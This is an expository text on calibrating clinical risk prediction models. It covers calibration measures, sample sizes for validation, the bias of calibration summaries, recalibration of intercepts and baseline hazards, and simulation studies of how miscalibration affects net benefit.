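Strong calibration is close to unattainable. In the simulations, four predictors with three possible values each made 81 combinations. A sample of 100 patients left many combinations with a single patient, so the observed event rate for each of those could only be 0% or 100%. Even with 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 to test it, the event rates of the 81 combinations did not lie on the diagonal; with 10 million for each, they did. Van Calster and colleagues advise modellers not to pursue strong calibration, because the attempt leads to complicated models that overfit.

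A model with moderate but not strong calibration can still misestimate risk for some kinds of patients. One simulated model had two coefficients that were too large and two that were too small, yet its calibration curve followed the diagonal perfectly because the errors for different kinds of patients cancelled out at each level of predicted risk. Separate plots for subgroups, such as women before and after the menopause, can reveal some of these errors, but researchers seldom draw them. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) covers 48 studies of models that predict whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth, none of which reported calibration within subgroups. It argues that calibration is the better test of whether a model serves a subgroup, because a low AUC there may mean only that the patients' risks are similar.

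### ADNEX in 894 women

ADNEX's developers built the model on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster and colleagues examined its performance in 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, all of whom had surgery for an ovarian tumour. The tumour was malignant in 434 of them (49%).

The AUC was 0.91, but the predicted risks added up to only about 353 cancers, giving an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23 (95% interval 1.17 to 1.29). The calibration intercept was 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01) and the slope 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05). The smooth curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal. Since the interval for the slope includes 1, the predictions were off mainly in their overall level.

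An intercept of 0.81 and a shortfall of nine percentage points in the average risk describe the same problem. Adding 0.81 to the log-odds raises a risk of 50% to 69%, but it barely changes the very low risks that most of the women with benign tumours had, so the average rises much less than risks near 50% do.

The next table gives the results of logistic recalibration, the correction described in the previous section. It includes the integrated calibration index, which is the average distance between the smooth curve and the diagonal over all the women. It also includes F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged women who have cancer.

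| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.228 | 1.000 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.810 | 0.000 |
| Calibration slope | 0.934 | 1.000 |
| Integrated calibration index | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity at a 10% threshold | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| Accuracy at a 10% threshold | 0.794 | 0.691 |
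| F1 at a 10% threshold | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Accuracy and F1 fell because the corrected risks put more women above the 10% threshold. The original model flagged 578 women and missed 20 cancers, while the corrected one flagged 696 and missed 7. Of the 118 extra women flagged, 13 had cancer and 105 did not, so the correction made 13 more classifications right and 105 more wrong. But at a 10% threshold, finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary operations, so finding 13 more is worth 117. This outweighs the 105 extra unnecessary operations, so net benefit rose slightly.

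The "after" column makes the correction look too good, because the researchers fitted it to the same 894 women on whom they measured it. This guaranteed a perfect ratio, intercept and slope. The cut-off with the lowest cost moved from 6% to 15%, although correct risks would put it at 10%, which suggests that a best cut-off chosen from a sample of this size is not very reliable.

### How many people a check needs

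With a small sample, a calibration curve can suggest that a model is miscalibrated even when its predicted risks are correct. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, took a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate and simulated outcomes assuming its predicted risks were correct. They drew 100 calibration curves, each from 100 patients with about 43 events. Where the model predicted a risk below 5%, the curves' estimated event rates ranged from about 0% to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%.

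The older advice was to have at least 100 events and 100 non-events to estimate the AUC and the calibration slope, and 200 of each to draw a smooth calibration curve. Van Calster and colleagues suggested the figure of 200 in the hierarchy paper, and added that the intercept and slope may be safer than a flexible curve in smaller samples. Snell (2021) found in simulations that samples of these sizes may not give precise estimates, particularly for calibration, because precision also depends on how widely the model's predictions are spread. If everyone has much the same predicted risk, the slope is hard to estimate.

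Riley and colleagues now treat the rules only as a starting point. They recommend calculating the sample for each model and setting from the expected event rate, AUC and distribution of predictions, and they provide software called pmvalsampsize to do it. For the covid-19 model, the calculation aimed at a 95% interval no wider than 0.3 for the slope, or roughly 0.85 to 1.15 around a slope of 1. According to *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, this took 949 patients with 408 events, against 423 patients for the observed-to-expected ratio and 347 for the AUC. Rare events push the total much higher. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) calculated that validating a model of heart valve failure, which happens to 1.8% of patients, would take 9,835 people, including 177 events. The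 slope again required the most people. Under the old minimum of 100 events for the slope, about 5,600 people would have been enough.

A larger validation sample does not remove all the uncertainty, because the model itself would have been different if its developers had recruited other patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) separates this source of variation from chance differences in who enters the validation sample. In its case study, variation in the model accounted for 78% of the variance of the calibration slope but only 12% of that of the Brier score. The ordinary confidence interval is reasonable for a hospital that wants to use one particular model as it stands, but not for someone judging how much evidence lies behind the model, because it leaves out most of the uncertainty about the slope.

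### Reducing the plot to one number

Researchers often want a single number to compare models or subgroups. The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk across groups, weighted by group size. It is 0.084 for Model B and 0.045 for Model C. The integrated calibration index is calculated in the same way from the smooth curve. Neither number shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, so neither can guide a correction. Both also tend to overestimate miscalibration.

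Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, explain how this bias arises. Suppose the true gap at some point on the curve is 0.010. Estimates from repeated samples scatter around that value, and some fall below zero. Ignoring the sign turns these into positive gaps, which raises the average estimate to 0.025 in their illustration. The bias is greatest when the true gap is small compared with the noise. A perfectly calibrated model, whose true index is zero, always has an estimated index above zero.

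They measured this bias with data from GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted one model to 8,830 patients and another to only 500, expecting the second to be poorly calibrated. They tested both on samples of increasing size and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

| Patients in the validation sample | Index, model fitted to 8,830 | Index, model fitted to 500 |
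|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0194 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0170 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0164 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0159 |

The models are the same in every row, so the index falls because its bias falls. With 32,000 patients, the poor model's error is 3.6 times the good model's, but with 500 it is only 1.5 times as large, and the good model's error of 0.0130 is barely above the 0.0120 that noise alone would produce. The bias also distorts comparisons between subgroups, because a small minority group will seem to have worse predictions than a large majority group even when the true errors are equal.

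The correction that removed the most bias in their simulations shrinks the whole error curve until the shrunken errors plus the expected noise match the observed average. For perfectly calibrated models, it cut the average index from 0.0245 to 0.0083. It overcorrected somewhat when the miscalibration was real and moderate, so it is most useful when the index is close to what noise alone would produce. This is the case for the recalibrated ADNEX model. Its expected calibration error was 0.017, but the bootstrap interval from resampling the same women lay entirely above that, from 0.019 to 0.050. This is probably because resampling adds noise, which the absolute values turn into extra error.

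The Hosmer-Lemeshow test reduces the plot to a p-value. It divides people into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and computes for each group

(observed events − expected events)² / (expected events × (1 − average predicted risk)).

A large total over the groups gives a small p-value, which is evidence against calibration. But the total depends as much on the number of people as on the size of the error. In a group of 50 people with a predicted risk of 10%, 8 events instead of the expected 5 add 2.0 to the total, although the event rate is 16%. In a group of 20,000, 2,100 events instead of 2,000 add 5.6, although the event rate is 10.5%. A badly calibrated model can therefore pass the test in a small study, and a model whose error would not affect any patient can fail it in a very large one. The p-value also does not show the direction of the error. Van Calster and colleagues call the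 test outdated. Ebrahim (2026), in a master's thesis on checking the fit of logistic regression models, compared about 30 tests of this kind and found several that performed well, but concluded that even these are not enough without a plot.

The test remains common. Of the 15 studies in *Risk prediction models for central venous catheter-related complications in children*, eight used it and only seven drew a calibration curve. Some studies treated a p-value above 0.05 as enough to prove calibration. *Risk prediction models for venous thromboembolism in stroke* covers seven studies. Five used the test, and none reported a calibration slope or intercept.

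### What guidelines ask for and what studies report

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the ADNEX paper, lists four essentials for any report on a risk model: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the event. It treats the observed-to-expected ratio, intercept and slope as optional because a smooth curve already shows what they measure. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, recommends reporting the slope and intercept alongside the plot where possible. There is a good case for including them, since the numbers needed to correct a model are hard to read off a graph.

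Published validation studies fall well short of either list. In their August 2026 review, *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement*, Whittle, Legha and colleagues examined studies of cancer prediction models published in June and July 2023. Of 287 studies, 89 included an external validation. Of those 89, 57 (64%) assessed calibration and 33 (37%) assessed clinical utility. In 78 of the 89, the researchers were validating a model they had developed in the same study.

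Reviews of other fields found that a smaller share of studies assessed calibration. Only 12 of the 169 studies in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* did so, as did 9 of the 45 in *Before Sepsis Strikes*, which covers sepsis after abdominal surgery. These figures are not directly comparable with the 64% for cancer, because both reviews also included studies without external validation. Both reviews cover AI models, and the kidney studies that assessed calibration were mostly those with stronger validation designs.

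A reported calibration result may still be unreliable. Even for ADNEX, which researchers have validated many times, *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* rates 12 of 15 validations as being at high risk of bias, mainly because the samples were small or left out people with missing data. Of the 89 cancer validations that Whittle and colleagues examined, only one reported a sample size calculation. In 31 of the 89, the patients came in clusters, such as different hospitals, but researchers did not check whether the model's performance differed between clusters in any of the 31.

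## How recalibration-in-the-large changes a model's intercept

Model B, which multiplies the odds of 1,000 people by 2.5, has a calibration intercept of −0.92. Adding −0.92 to the model's intercept multiplies everyone's odds by 0.4, which cancels the factor of 2.5 and gives each of the three groups its true risk. In practice nobody knows the true risks, so a clinic has to estimate the constant to add from its own patients.

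### Estimating one number

The clinic needs a sample of local patients whose outcomes it knows, ideally everyone it saw over some period. For each patient it calculates the old model's linear predictor, z. It then fits a logistic regression to the outcomes, holding the weight of z at 1, so that the constant a is the only number left to estimate:

log-odds of the event = a + z.

Statisticians call a term with a fixed weight an offset. The clinic adds its estimate of *a* to the old intercept and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

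Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, applied recalibration-in-the-large to a model that predicts whether a man's prostate cancer is indolent (unlikely to harm him). The model was developed on 409 men, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Among 278 men from a screening programme, 49% had indolent cancer, and the model's predictions were far too low. The estimate of a was 2.58, which raised the intercept from about 1.1 to 3.7. The weights of the seven predictors did not change, and the AUC stayed at 0.75.

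As Feng points out in the university lecture *Updating risk prediction models*, the method needs only a model's predictions, so it also works for models whose inner workings the clinic cannot see. The clinic converts each predicted risk to log-odds and uses the result as z. It must check for predictions of exactly 0% or 100%, which some tree-based methods produce, because they have no finite log-odds and adding a constant cannot change them.

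### Why predicted and observed events come out equal

The regression chooses the value of a that makes the observed outcomes most probable. Let y be 1 for a patient who had the event and 0 for one who did not, and let p be the patient's risk after the shift. The logarithm of the probability of all the outcomes is the sum over patients of

y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p).

If a rises slightly, ln(p) rises at the rate 1 − p and ln(1 − p) falls at the rate p. Each patient therefore adds y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p to the rate of change, which simplifies to y − p. At the maximum these contributions sum to zero, so

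sum of y = sum of p.

The left side is the observed number of events and the right side is the number that the updated model predicts. The fit therefore restores calibration-in-the-large exactly in the patients used for it. Every patient's p rises with a, so the sum of p rises from zero to the number of patients as a increases. It equals the observed number of events at exactly one value of a, provided that at least one patient had the event and at least one did not.

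Software finds the solution in a few steps. Each step changes a by the gap between observed and predicted events, divided by the sum of p(1 − p), which is the rate at which the predicted total rises with a. The steps for Model B, with 100 events among the 1,000 people, are as follows.

| Value of a | Predicted events | Gap to the 100 observed | Sum of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 184.2 | −84.2 | 111.7 |
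| −0.754 | 112.3 | −12.3 | 79.5 |
| −0.910 | 100.5 | −0.5 | 73.4 |
| −0.916 | 100.0 | 0 | 73.1 |

The final value is the logarithm of 0.4. The average prediction has fallen from 18.4% to 10%.

The update multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so the ratio between any two people's odds does not change. In Model B, the high group's odds are 26 times the low group's both before and after the update. Each predictor's odds ratio (e raised to the power of its coefficient) and the AUC also stay the same. Ratios between risks do change. The high group's risk was about 10 times the low group's before the update (62.5% against 6.0%) and 16 times after it (40% against 2.5%).

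The calibration slope does not change either, because adding a constant to z does not change the weight a regression would give it. *A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk* describes a model that predicts pneumonia in patients with severe injuries. Its average prediction for Dutch patients was 6.4%, but 10.6% developed pneumonia. Its slope was about 0.6; low predictions were too low, and high predictions appeared too high. Updating the intercept left the slope at about 0.6. Raising every predicted risk improved the low predictions, but it must have made the highest ones less accurate.

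### How many events the estimate needs

The sum of p(1 − p) also determines how precise the estimate of a is. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give the formula:

standard error of a = 1/√(sum of p(1 − p)).

For the updated Model B, the high group contributes 150 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 36 to the sum of p(1 − p), the middle group 22.5 and the low group 14.6. The total is 73.1 and the standard error is 0.117. The 600 people in the low group supply a fifth of the information because most of them were very unlikely to have the event. When an event is rare, p(1 − p) is close to p, so the sum is close to the number of events and the standard error is a little more than 1 divided by the square root of that number.

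The next table shows how the error for Model B shrinks as the clinic collects data on more patients. The last two columns give the range in which the updated risk would fall in 95 of 100 such samples.

| Local patients | Events | Standard error of a | Risk given to the middle group (true risk 10%) | Risk given to the high group (true risk 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 0.23 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 30% to 51% |
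| 500 | 50 | 0.17 | 7.4% to 13.3% | 33% to 48% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.12 | 8.1% to 12.3% | 35% to 46% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.08 | 8.6% to 11.6% | 36% to 44% |
| 4,000 | 400 | 0.06 | 9.0% to 11.1% | 37% to 43% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many patients. Pavlou and colleagues checked the formula in many settings, using 10,000 simulated samples for each, and found standard errors close to the formula's. With an event rate of 10% and an AUC of 0.85, the standard error was 0.160 with 50 events, 0.113 with 100 and 0.079 with 200.

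Whether 100 events are enough depends on how close people's risks are to the decision threshold. The middle group would cross a 20% threshold only if the estimate of a were too high by 0.81, which is more than three standard errors even with 25 events. A small sample would therefore be enough to stop Model B from flagging these 250 people. But for a patient whose true risk is 18%, an error of 0.13 is enough to change the decision.

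The slope can take many more patients to estimate than the constant. In Pavlou and colleagues' calculations for an event rate of 10%, estimating the constant with a standard error of 0.15 requires between 51 and 58 events, depending on the AUC. Estimating the slope with the same standard error requires 202 events if the AUC is 0.64, but only 51 if it is 0.80. A clinic with few patients and a model that ranks them poorly can therefore estimate the constant long before it has enough events to estimate the slope as precisely.

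Updating a model's intercept makes it more accurate, on average, only when the original error is larger than the standard error of the estimated correction. If the true calibration intercept is −0.05, for example, a clinic that updates the model on 100 events replaces an error of 0.05 with a random error that is typically about twice as large.

### The shortcut through the averages

If a clinic has only the average of its patients' predictions, dividing the odds of the observed event rate by the odds of that average and multiplying everyone's odds by the result can give the wrong correction. For Model B, the event rate of 10% has odds of 0.111 and the average prediction of 18.4% has odds of 0.226, which gives a factor of 0.49, but the right factor is 0.4. Applying 0.49 lowers the average prediction to 11.6%, so the model still predicts 116 events instead of 100.

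The shortcut is exact for a person whose prediction equals the average, since it takes 18.4% to 10%. But no one in the sample has that prediction, and the same factor has different effects on different risks. If x is the factor, a risk of p becomes

p × x/(1 − p + p × x).

For a small p this is close to p × x, so the low group's risk falls by about half, from 6.0% to 3.1%. For a large p the denominator is smaller, so the risk falls proportionally less, from 62.5% to 45.1% in the high group. That group accounts for about half of the events that Model B predicts, so the total falls by less than it would under the shortcut.

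The odds ratio is not collapsible, meaning that a ratio which holds for every individual does not hold for the average. Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari (2021), in *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models*, give an example with two groups of equal size. Their true risks are 1/10 and 1/2, and a model predicts 1/7 and 3/5. In each group the true odds are exactly two thirds of the predicted odds. But the average true risk is 0.300 and the average prediction is 0.371, and the ratio of their odds is 0.725. Whether predictions are too high or too low, using the ratio of the average odds as the correction factor gives a factor too close to 1 and corrects too little.

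The bias grows with the spread of the predictions, and good discrimination requires spread. The table below compares three models whose odds have all been multiplied by 2.5, in a population where 10% have the event. The first model gives everyone the same risk, and the others are Models A and B. The right correction factor is 0.4 for all three.

| Model | AUC | Average prediction | Shortcut's factor | Average after the shortcut |
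|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk for everyone | 0.50 | 21.7% | 0.40 | 10.0% |
| Model A | 0.72 | 19.6% | 0.45 | 11.1% |
| Model B | 0.81 | 18.4% | 0.49 | 11.6% |

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose a better approximation for a clinic that knows the average prediction m, the variance of the predictions v (the average squared distance from m) and the event rate r. It should solve this equation for x:

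m × x/D + v × x(1 − x)/D³ = r, where D = 1 − m(1 − x).

The first term is the updated risk of a person with the average prediction, and the shortcut uses only this term. The second term adjusts for the spread. For Model B, v is 0.039 and the solution is 0.42, which brings the average prediction to 10.4%.

In their simulations, this correction removed at least half of the shortcut's bias whenever the AUC was 0.9 or lower, and often much more. It did worse than the shortcut in only one setting, where the AUC was above 0.93 and the event rate rose from 10% to 15%. The improvement may also be small. In an example from the documentation for their software, predtools' *Intercept Adjustment*, a model with four weak predictors moves from a setting with an event rate of 29% to one with 12%. The correction gives a factor of 0.312, compared with 0.334 from the shortcut.

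Sadatsafavi and colleagues give an example from practice, a model that predicts pain after surgery. Janssen and colleagues had applied it to new patients, whose average predicted risk was 57.7%, although only 36.1% had the outcome. The shortcut gave them a factor of 0.414, and calibration improved greatly. Sadatsafavi and colleagues arrived at 0.375. For a patient with a predicted risk of 60%, the updated risk would be 38% with a factor of 0.414 and 36% with 0.375. This example does not test the correction, because the 0.375 depends on a variance of the predictions that they estimated from the published calibration plot.

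In a second example, Sadatsafavi and colleagues had individual patient data. The model, ACCEPT, predicts whether a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, will have a flare-up within 12 months. Its developers built it on patients who had already had flare-ups, and it overestimated the risk for those who had not. Sadatsafavi and colleagues corrected it using 571 patients without previous flare-ups, 195 of whom then had one.

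| Outcome | Offset model | Shortcut | Variance-based correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flare-up | 0.358 | 0.403 | 0.362 |
| Severe flare-up | 0.338 | 0.381 | 0.337 |

The shortcut's factors are almost 13% too high, and the corrected ones are within 2%. The difference in predicted risk is modest. A prediction of 50% becomes 29% with the shortcut and 26% with the offset model. Still, a clinic that has individual predictions and outcomes has no reason to accept the shortcut's error, since the offset model is hardly more work.

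### When only the event rate is known

Sometimes a hospital knows how common an event is among its patients but has no outcomes to match with individual predictions. Bayes' rule offers a way to adjust the model. It splits a person's odds into two parts:

odds of the event for a person with characteristics x = odds of the event rate × (how common x is among people with the event)/(how common x is among people without it).

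Suppose that people with the event look the same in the old and new settings, and that people without it do too. The last fraction is then the same in both places, and only the event rate differs. A calibrated model from the old setting needs one change:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new event rate)/(odds of the old event rate).

Recalibration-in-the-large adds a constant to the predicted log-odds, which changes the model's intercept. In van Amsterdam's simulation, the odds of the event rose fourfold, from 0.25 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, which explains the shift of that size in the simulation.

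The formula resembles the biased shortcut, but it is exact here because it rests on a different assumption about the new patients. Suppose we move Model B, with its risks corrected, from a population with an event rate of 10% to one with a rate of 20%. Several situations are possible, including these three.

| | People with the event look the same, and so do people without it | The mix of patients is the same, but everyone's odds are higher | The patients are riskier, and the predictors explain all of it |
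|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average prediction before any update | 11.9% | 10% | 20% |
| Right factor for the odds | 2.25 | 2.87 | 1 |
| True risk in the middle group | 20% | 24% | 10% |

In the first column the formula is right, because 0.25/0.111 is 2.25. That scenario is plausible for diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms that the model uses. In the second column, an exposure that the model leaves out has raised everyone's odds. The factor of 2.25 is too small there, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues' criticism applies. The third column matches van Amsterdam's account of prognosis when only the patient mix changes. The model is already correct in that case, so any update would make it worse.

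The formula was far off for two models in Vergouwe and colleagues' data. For the prostate cancer model, the event rate rose from 20% to 49%, so the formula would add about 1.4 to the intercept, but the offset model gave 2.58. The second model predicts death within six months of a brain injury. The death rate was 24% in its original patients and 34% in the new ones, so the formula would add about 0.5. The calibration intercept was −0.01, so the predictors had already accounted for the whole difference, and the formula would have raised a correct risk of 34% to 46%.

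A hospital can avoid guessing if it has its patients' characteristics as well as the event rate. It can compute the model's predictions for these patients without knowing their outcomes, then find the constant that, added to every patient's log-odds, makes the average prediction equal the known rate. The offset model satisfies the same condition, and this method gives the right factor in all three columns of the table. It still assumes that the event rate is accurate and that the model's error shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount.

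### When the training data were sampled by outcome

The formula's assumption is safest when the developers caused the difference in event rates, for example by sampling only some of the people who did not have the event. When an event is rare, collecting data on everyone who did not have it can be wasteful. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss a data set on international conflict with 303,814 observations, each covering a pair of countries in one year. Only 1,042 of these observations were of countries at war. They argue that researchers could keep all the wars and a small random sample of the other observations, and lose little precision.

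A model fitted to such a sample greatly overestimates the risk of war, but only its intercept is wrong. A short proof in *MMIL* (2024), a paper on finding cells associated with disease, uses Bayes' rule to show that sampling adds the same constant to every observation's log-odds if the chance of entering the sample depends only on the outcome. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) shows that in large samples the other coefficients are estimated correctly, and that adding the logarithm of the sampling rate corrects the intercept.

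If the developers kept all events and a share k of the non-events, a prediction s from the sampled data becomes

p = k × s/(1 − s + k × s).

If the sample includes one in 100 of the peaceful pairs, k is 0.01 and the constant is ln(0.01) = −4.6. Adding this constant to the intercept changes a prediction of 50% to 1%.

Developers can make the same correction when they know the event rate instead of the sampling rate. *A clinical prediction model for predicting the surgical site infection* compared equal numbers of patients with and without an infection after surgery to fix a broken bone in Tehran. The infection rate in the city's research hospitals was about 8%. Since the odds of infection in the sample were 1, the constant added to the intercept was the logarithm of 0.08/0.92, or −2.44, which changed the intercept from 0.78 to −1.66. For a patient whose other terms sum to zero, the predicted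 risk drops from 69% to 16%. An error in the 8% would affect every patient's predicted risk. If the true rate were 6%, the risk for the patient in this example should be 12% instead of 16%.

The correction requires random sampling within each outcome. King and Zeng warn against combining all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The hospital's patients also differ from the rest of the country in their readiness to seek care and their access to specialists, so the sample distorts more than the event rate. Choosing the comparison group from people who had the same liver test and turned out to be healthy would solve this, but the results would apply only to the kind of people who take the test.

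If a model has the wrong form, for instance because it treats a curved relationship as a straight line, different sampling rates lead to different coefficients, even when the sampling is random. According to *Local case-control sampling* (2013), logistic regression fits most closely where risks are near 50%. Adding or removing non-events changes which people are in that region. Changing the intercept cannot correct the resulting differences in coefficients.

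Methods other than logistic regression raise further difficulties. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) notes that the formula removes only the effect of the sampling and leaves any other error in the model. For random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports that the average prediction after the correction still depended on the sampling rate and on how the trees were grown. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, reports that the formula does not work for SMOTE, which creates artificial events by interpolating between real ones. The formula assumes that resampling does not change the characteristics of people with the event, but the artificial events do change them.

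### Models of the time to an event

Many medical models predict when an event will happen, because some patients leave a study before its end and their outcomes remain unknown. The usual method is the Cox model, which has no intercept. It works with the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs among people who have not yet had it. The model's predicted risk by time t is

1 − exp(−H(t) × e^z).

Here z is the patient's linear predictor, and H(t) is the baseline cumulative hazard, the hazard added up to time t for a person whose z is zero. H(t) sets the general level of the risks, as the intercept does in a logistic model. To update it, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* fits a Cox model to the new patients with the weight of z fixed at 1 and re-estimates H(t). The ranking of patients by risk stays the same, as in the logistic case.

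The standard estimate of H(t) rises each time a patient has the event, by 1 divided by the sum of e^z over the patients still under observation. As a result, if we multiply each patient's e^z by H at the end of that patient's follow-up, the products add up to exactly the number of events. This corresponds to the condition that the offset model satisfies, and it accounts for differences in length of follow-up.

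The two kinds of update have slightly different effects. A logistic update multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, and a baseline update does the same to everyone's cumulative hazard. Doubling either one raises a risk of 2% to about 4%, but a risk of 50% rises to 67% if the odds double and to 75% if the cumulative hazard doubles. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* applies both updates to patients with acute stroke, using the logistic update for models of a yes-or-no outcome and the baseline update for a model of survival.

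A clinic can also take a model's coefficients and intercept from different groups of patients. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* fits a logistic model to the combined data from several sources, then estimates the intercept on the target patients alone. It compares this to a technique for survival models that updates the baseline to a more recent period. This makes sense because estimating the many coefficients takes a lot of data and estimating the intercept takes little.

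The newest version of ACCEPT combines most of these ideas. In *ACCEPT 3.0*, Lim, Mehareen and colleagues (2026) tested the previous version on 5,181 patients with COPD in 18 countries. That version predicted an average 12-month risk of 45%, but only 26% of patients had a flare-up, and the observed risk ranged from 11% in South Korea to 46% in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The team fitted a Cox model with a separate constant for each country and a shared slope of 0.91. A patient with a risk of 26% in a country whose constant is zero would have a risk of 41% in the United Kingdom and 15% in South Korea.

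The update raised the observed-to-expected ratio from 0.57 to 0.99 and the AUC from 0.73 to 0.75. Separate constants for each country leave the ranking within a country unchanged but can reorder patients from different countries, which probably explains the higher AUC. Lim and colleagues measured both figures on the patients they had used for the update, so new patients may not show the same improvement. Some countries contributed very few people, such as Norway with 39, and they found poor calibration in some of the small samples.

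For places outside the 18 countries, Lim and colleagues plotted each country's constant against its observed risk and found a nearly straight line, which explained about 88% of the variation. A hospital could look up last year's flare-up rate in its records and read its own constant off the line. This updates the constant from a known event rate, using a relationship estimated from data instead of derived from an assumption about who the patients are. But the line is fitted to only 18 points, and they recommend separate validation in each new country.

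## Simulation studies, where the true risks are known

Researchers can observe a real person's outcome but not their risk. In a simulation, they write the rule that gives each imaginary person a risk, then use a random-number generator to determine whether the event happens. They can apply a prediction model to the same people and compare its risks with the true ones, which avoids smoothing the outcomes and the noise that comes with it.

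Researchers can also repeat a simulation thousands of times and change one thing at a time. For example, Sadatsafavi and colleagues plotted the true calibration curves of models fitted to 1,000 simulated people next to the curve of the same kind of model fitted to an unlimited number. The difference between the curves is the error caused by the small sample, and any error left with unlimited data comes from the model's form.

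A simulation can show the effect of an error, such as an intercept that is too high by 1, but not how often the error occurs in practice. Simulated predictors also tend to be tidier than real ones, often with normal distributions and few or simple correlations.

### Adding set errors to a correct model

Van Calster and Vickers started with correct risks and distorted them by known amounts. Each simulated person had one predictor, x, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 in people without the event and between 0.25 and 4 in people with it, which gave AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998. The event rate was 1%, 20% or 70%. Each setting had 500,000 people, so chance had almost no effect on the results.

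Bayes' rule gives the true risk at each value of x. With an event rate of 20% and a mean x of 1 in people with the event, the AUC is 0.76 and the true log-odds are x − 1.89. Van Calster and Vickers then shifted everyone's log-odds by up to 2 in either direction, or changed the calibration slope to between 0.25 and 2 while keeping the average predicted risk correct. The AUC stayed the same each time.

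The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people in this setting, calculated from the two normal distributions. In the "too spread out" column the calibration slope is 0.25, so a person with a true risk of 13% gets a prediction of 0.9%, and a person with a true risk of 53% gets 96%.

| Threshold | Correct risks | Log-odds 1 too high | Log-odds 1 too low | Too spread out | Treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
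| 10% | 126 | 117 | 103 | 105 | 111 |
| 20% | 77 | 48 | 48 | 73 | 0 |
| 30% | 46 | 0 | 23 | 45 | −143 |
| 40% | 26 | −29 | 10 | 19 | −333 |
| 60% | 6 | −41 | 2 | −43 | −1,000 |

Van Calster and Vickers found that miscalibration always lowered net benefit and sometimes made a model harmful. At a threshold of 30%, a model whose log-odds are 1 too high is no better than treating no one, and at higher thresholds it is worse. At a threshold of 10%, a model whose log-odds are 1 too low is worse than treating everyone. Risks that are too spread out do harm at both low and high thresholds, because the low risks are too low and the high risks too high. The correct risks never do harm, which follows from the theorem on calibrated models.

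Hoessly has a formula that separates the two things at work here. One part is the net benefit the model would have if the predicted risks of the people it flags were right. The other is a correction for the gap between those people's predicted risks and their event rate:

net benefit = s/(1 − t) × (m − t) + s/(1 − t) × (q − m).

Here s is the share of people flagged, t the threshold, m the average predicted risk among the flagged and q their event rate. At a threshold of 50%, Model B from the earlier examples flags 15% of people, with an average predicted risk of 62.5% and an event rate of 40%. The first part is 0.0375, which is positive because the model overstates the risks. The second part corrects for this and is −0.0675, so the net benefit is −0.03.

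Van Calster and Vickers also report that net benefit was less sensitive to miscalibration when the threshold was close to the event rate. In the table, this holds for risks that are too spread out, which lower net benefit by only 4 per 1,000 at a threshold of 20%, because their calibration curve crosses the diagonal nearby, at 28%. But a constant error in either direction lowers net benefit by 28 per 1,000 at 20%, which is more than at 10%. Near the event rate, the model can still lose a lot of net benefit before it becomes harmful, because treating everyone and treating no one are both poor policies there.

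Miscalibration also reduced net benefit less when discrimination was better. When the mean of x in people with the event was 2 instead of 1, which raised the AUC to 0.92, log-odds that were 1 too high lowered the net benefit at a 40% threshold from 103 to 83 per 1,000. In the table, the same error lowered it from 26 to −29. A stronger predictor spreads people's true risks further apart, so fewer people have risks in the range where the error changes the decision.

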